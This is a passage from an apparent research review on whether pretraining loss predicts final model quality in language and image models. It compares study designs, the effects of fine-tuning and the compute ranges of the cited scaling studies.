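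*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) supports the second half of this prediction. The researchers pretrained 50 versions of a language model with 1 billion parameters, varying the data, the training objective and other settings. They then fine-tuned each version and tested whether measures taken after pretraining could predict which of two versions would do better. Perplexity was misleading, and measures designed to predict fine-tuning results cut the error rate in these comparisons by more than half.

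All 50 versions were the same size, so they lacked the large differences in loss that make forecasts easier. Their data and objectives also varied, which can change how loss relates to quality even before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure comes from fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned models may still be predictable as a group. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks at the best results among models with similar pretraining compute instead of the average, for example the accuracy that only one in twenty of these models exceeds. This upper edge followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, although individual models varied with later training and data choices. The curve uses compute rather than loss, but it suggests that pretraining may limit what later training can achieve without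 determining a particular developer's results.

Image models are also trained further after pretraining, and this changed the output of both Movie Gen and Stable Diffusion 3. Later training can therefore make loss a less reliable predictor of quality for images as well as text. Esser and colleagues, who gave the strongest evidence for images, correlated loss with quality before that stage. The closest comparison would be to tune several pretrained image models with known losses in the same way and check whether their quality ranking stayed the same.

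Much of the text evidence also comes from models that had only been pretrained. Lourie and colleagues sorted the scores of models with no instruction tuning, and the accuracy dip in Pythia occurred during pretraining, so later training can't have caused either result. It may still make finished language models harder to predict than finished image models, particularly where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning.

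### Researchers have given text the harder test

The apparent difference between media may come mainly from how researchers design their studies. Image studies often compare a few sizes of one model and report an averaged score. Text studies often compare models trained on different data and plot dozens of tasks separately. If the design is the cause, loss should predict quality reliably in every medium under the first design and less reliably under the second.

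| Test | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models, averaged score | Gadre and colleagues forecast a 17-task average to within 4% | Esser and colleagues' GenEval average rose with every increase in size |
| Similar models, separate skills | Lourie and colleagues found 18 of 46 tasks predictable | Three of Esser and colleagues' six GenEval skills rose at every step |
| Different data or encodings | Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curve shifted with the training text | Xu, He and colleagues found weak correlations between loss and FID across autoencoders |

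Both columns get worse from top to bottom, as this explanation predicts. The middle row is the least certain because the two counts use different criteria. Of the other three image skills, only colours had a large reversal. That could mean image skills are more regular, or only that six simple skills on a standard test are easier to predict than 46 tasks, many of them too hard for the models.

The changes in the last row aren't comparable either. Switching autoencoders changes what the image loss measures, while researchers can measure all their language models on the same validation text. A closer match to the text experiments would change the mix of training images but keep the autoencoder and validation images fixed.

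The range of compute also matters, because a bend in a curve is easier to miss over a short range. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training the models of Gadre and colleagues took from roughly $10^{16}$ operations (if the smallest had 20 tokens per parameter) to nearly $10^{22}$, a factor of several hundred thousand.

The image models covered a much narrower range of compute. Esser and colleagues trained every size for the same number of steps on the same number of pictures. Their four models with GenEval scores differ about tenfold in compute, assuming parameters grow as the cube of depth, which fits the two sizes they give. They also measured validation loss between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, which extends the range for that measure to about a hundredfold. Infinity's five sizes differ about 38-fold in parameters. Besnier and colleagues'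 video models range from 20 million to 9 billion parameters and differ about 500-fold in compute.

At least one text study, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, covers about the same hundredfold range of compute as the image study, with 255 models trained using $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. A narrow range hides jumps that lie outside it, but it also makes a weak trend harder to distinguish from noise, as happened with BoolQ. The strong correlation in the image study is therefore evidence that loss predicts image quality within that range. It provides little evidence about what would happen over the much longer ranges on which some language tasks stayed at chance and then improved.
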